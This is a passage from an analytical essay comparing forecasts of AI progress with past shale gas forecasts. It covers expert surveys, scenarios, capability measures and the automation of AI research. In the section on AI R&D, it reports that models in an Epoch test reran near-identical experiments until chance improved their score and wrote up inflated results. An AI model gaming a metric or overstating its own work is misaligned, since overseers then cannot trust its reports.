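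The forecaster Dan Mayland had come much closer than the panel. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland gives a 40% chance that AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, twice the panel's median. Mayland started from the problems' record. They had existed for roughly a century on average, and mathematicians had solved only one. Mayland went higher than that record suggested mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one.

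Devon Energy's purchase of Mitchell had been a similar clue for gas forecasters. Hassabis's estimate was only a few months too early, but press reports had linked it to a different problem, about fluid flow, and a different company reached the result first. Insiders' confidence was a decent guide to the timing but not to the details. Insiders can also be wrong about timing, as Donald Tusk was when he expected commercial shale gas in Poland by 2014.

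### Scenarios without a mechanism

In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in AI's capability, safety and use, in who controls it, and in relations between countries. Unlike most EIA side cases, each scenario changes several of these together. The scenarios range from one in which AI disappoints its users and investors to one in which a company says it has launched artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the evidence seems to support the claim. AGI here means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work.

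The British scenarios describe what AI can do and leave open how it came to do it, so none of them depends on a particular technical breakthrough. EIA's model, by contrast, could not include a breakthrough in shale without a cost, a yield and a starting date for it. Forecasters in 2005 could have written a gas scenario like the British ones by assuming, without explaining why, that US gas output would double by 2025 at a low price, and then asking what would happen to import terminals and coal plants.

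This freedom makes the scenarios vague. The British set gives no output figures or probabilities for its scenarios, so no outcome could clearly fall outside their range. Progress up to 2026 fits the disappointing scenario poorly, and the most capable one is still possible.

Murphy and colleagues used three scenarios for the end of 2030 and attached percentages to them. In the slow scenario, capabilities stay close to their 2025 level. The rapid scenario is closest to what the heads of AI companies predict. The average expert expected that in 2030, 28% of the panel would choose the slow scenario as the best match to reality and 23% would choose the rapid one, leaving 49% for the moderate one. These figures are forecasts of how the panel will vote, which is slightly different from the chance that each scenario comes true.

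AI progress in mathematics has already exceeded the slow scenario. But no outcome can fall outside the full set of scenarios, because panelists must pick the best match, and anything faster than the rapid scenario still counts as rapid. In 2006, EIA could have covered every high outcome in the same way by adding a category called "more than 25 Tcf in 2030", but that would have helped planners only if EIA had also said how likely it was. The probabilities panelists gave each AI scenario are likewise the part of the forecast worth scoring.

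Asking many people, unlike running one model, also captures how much they disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and experts' doubts about their own forecasts for 49%. If variation here means variance, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert's own. The wider spread does not correct an error that everyone shares, as the gas forecasters of 2003 to 2005 showed.

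The same institute's spring 2026 survey gives a very wide range of dates for AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This range expresses uncertainty more honestly than AEO2006 did, but it could still be centred on the wrong date.

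### No unit for capability

Gas output is easy to score, because everyone can measure it in the same units. AI capability has no agreed unit.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by how long the software tasks a model can complete would take a skilled person. The result depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that the length of tasks models complete half the time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, an increase of more than a thousandfold. At 80% reliability, the record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, about an eighth as long. A company that checks every result can use the longer figure, but one that has to trust the model without checking will care more about the shorter one. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving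 rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A model can score high on a broad index and still fall short on real work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the score was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, but call it "just one data point". The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

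Even a forecast about a mathematical proof can be hard to score. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof as well as accept it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The institute's rules also require publication and a two-year wait, so it could not recognize the solution before late 2028. If "solved" means recognized by the institute, the Metaculus range that seemed too late may be right, and "not by 2030", to which the expert panel implicitly gave an 80% chance, may still be the outcome.

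The answer also depends on the question's rules. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about an AI that works alone and whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. With 17 forecasters, the median was December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count because Alpöge and Claude worked together.

Gas forecasters could also reason about upper limits, because rock holds a finite amount of gas and a glut lowers the price until companies drill less. Scores on AI tests stop at 100%, but nobody knows of a similar ceiling on the abilities behind them, so a reasonable high case for AI in 2035 is harder to define.

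### When AI works on AI

In the Barnett, companies that drilled more wells learned to drill cheaper ones. AI could have a much stronger feedback loop, because AI systems might do the research that improves them. Forecasters disagree about how much difference that would make. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters on the subject because people were drawing such different conclusions from the same measurements.

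A simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, shows why. If AI takes over a share a of research work and does it m times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / m)

| Share of research that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Limit if AI's part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
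| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The shares are invented, and the formula assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before. Under it, people remain the bottleneck until AI can do almost everything. Then small changes in the last few percent have very large effects. A forecaster who can't tell 95% from 99% can't say whether the limit is 20 or 100. Shale was similarly sensitive near the break-even price, but falling gas prices and a shortage of rigs slowed its loop. Limited computing power may slow AI in the same way. Bogaart and colleagues report that yearly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

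*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can do the whole job of AI R&D. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method, then compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the published method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% once the researchers allowed for slower training, and it seemed to have copied older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that probably knew the paper came closer but still did not match its method.

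Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, and noted that agents make the most progress where success is easy to verify. This may explain how AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis six weeks after Epoch published its test. A proof checker can verify every step exactly, while training experiments are expensive and their results are noisy.

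The Epoch result is good evidence about how the models it tested perform on one task, but weak evidence about how long the gap will last. Mitchell's disappointing horizontal wells of 1998 were a poor guide to what Devon achieved four years later. Expectations for AI have also risen. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that in 2023 nearly 3,000 AI researchers thought AI might be able to fine-tune an open-source language model by itself as soon as 2028. By 2026 Epoch's agents were designing and running whole series of training experiments, and were being faulted for not having invented anything.

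The index record doesn't prove that the loop has started either. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's faster progress comes mostly from reasoning training, which sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier, before coding agents were good enough to help much. If the loop were already strong, each company's progress should keep accelerating, but so far each has sped up once and then held a fairly steady pace.

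### The technologies that did not boom

The main objection to using shale as a precedent is that people remember it because it surprised them. An analyst who picked other examples could argue the opposite. City Journal quotes a 1974 book in which the editors of *U.S. News and World Report* predicted that the combustion engine would disappear before 2000. Oil companies also spent decades trying to produce oil by heating oil shale. AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, reports that Shell and Chevron gave up their Colorado projects, though a few other companies carried on.

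In 2007 Congress required 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuels, such as ethanol made from grass, wood and crop waste, for 2022. The government eventually cut that year's requirement to 0.63 billion gallons, and companies met most of it with gas from landfills and similar sources instead of ethanol.

The 2022 tournament strengthens the objection, because the people who underestimated AI overestimated other technologies. Their median forecasts for carbon capture were 32 to 60 times too high. General pessimism about technology evidently doesn't explain their errors, and advice to expect more progress everywhere would have made their energy forecasts worse.

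Comparing shale with other booms helps a little in forecasting AI. Solar power is the best comparison, and Pielke's *Hits and Misses* shows that installations far exceeded the International Energy Agency's scenarios. Companies produce both wells and solar panels in large numbers, so they can compare results and improve within months. A plant that heats oil shale or ferments wood is a large, slow investment, and a company might build only one. AI is more like the wells, with many quick experiments and new models every few months. But this pattern rests on a handful of cases, and coal seam gas does not fit it, though it also came from thousands of small wells.

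The research group AI Impacts has studied how often technological trends jump, using a larger set of cases. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons (measured by explosive power per kilogram), each advanced a trend by more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five more each advanced a trend by 10 to 100 years. These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain them (AI Impacts, 2015). In a separate analysis, AI Impacts calls jumps of more than ten years rare and finds the arguments that AGI will be an exception unconvincing, though "not decisively so".

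By that yardstick, the recent record on the Epoch index is a small jump. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress. Slickwater is harder to classify because it equaled about 50 years of progress at the rate Rogner had assumed, but only about six at the rate of Mitchell's earlier gains in recovery per well.

The survey is therefore good evidence against expecting one new model to leap decades ahead of the last. It is much weaker evidence that AI progress will stay within forecasters' ranges, because shale gas exceeded EIA's ranges through years of fast, fairly steady growth from a small base.
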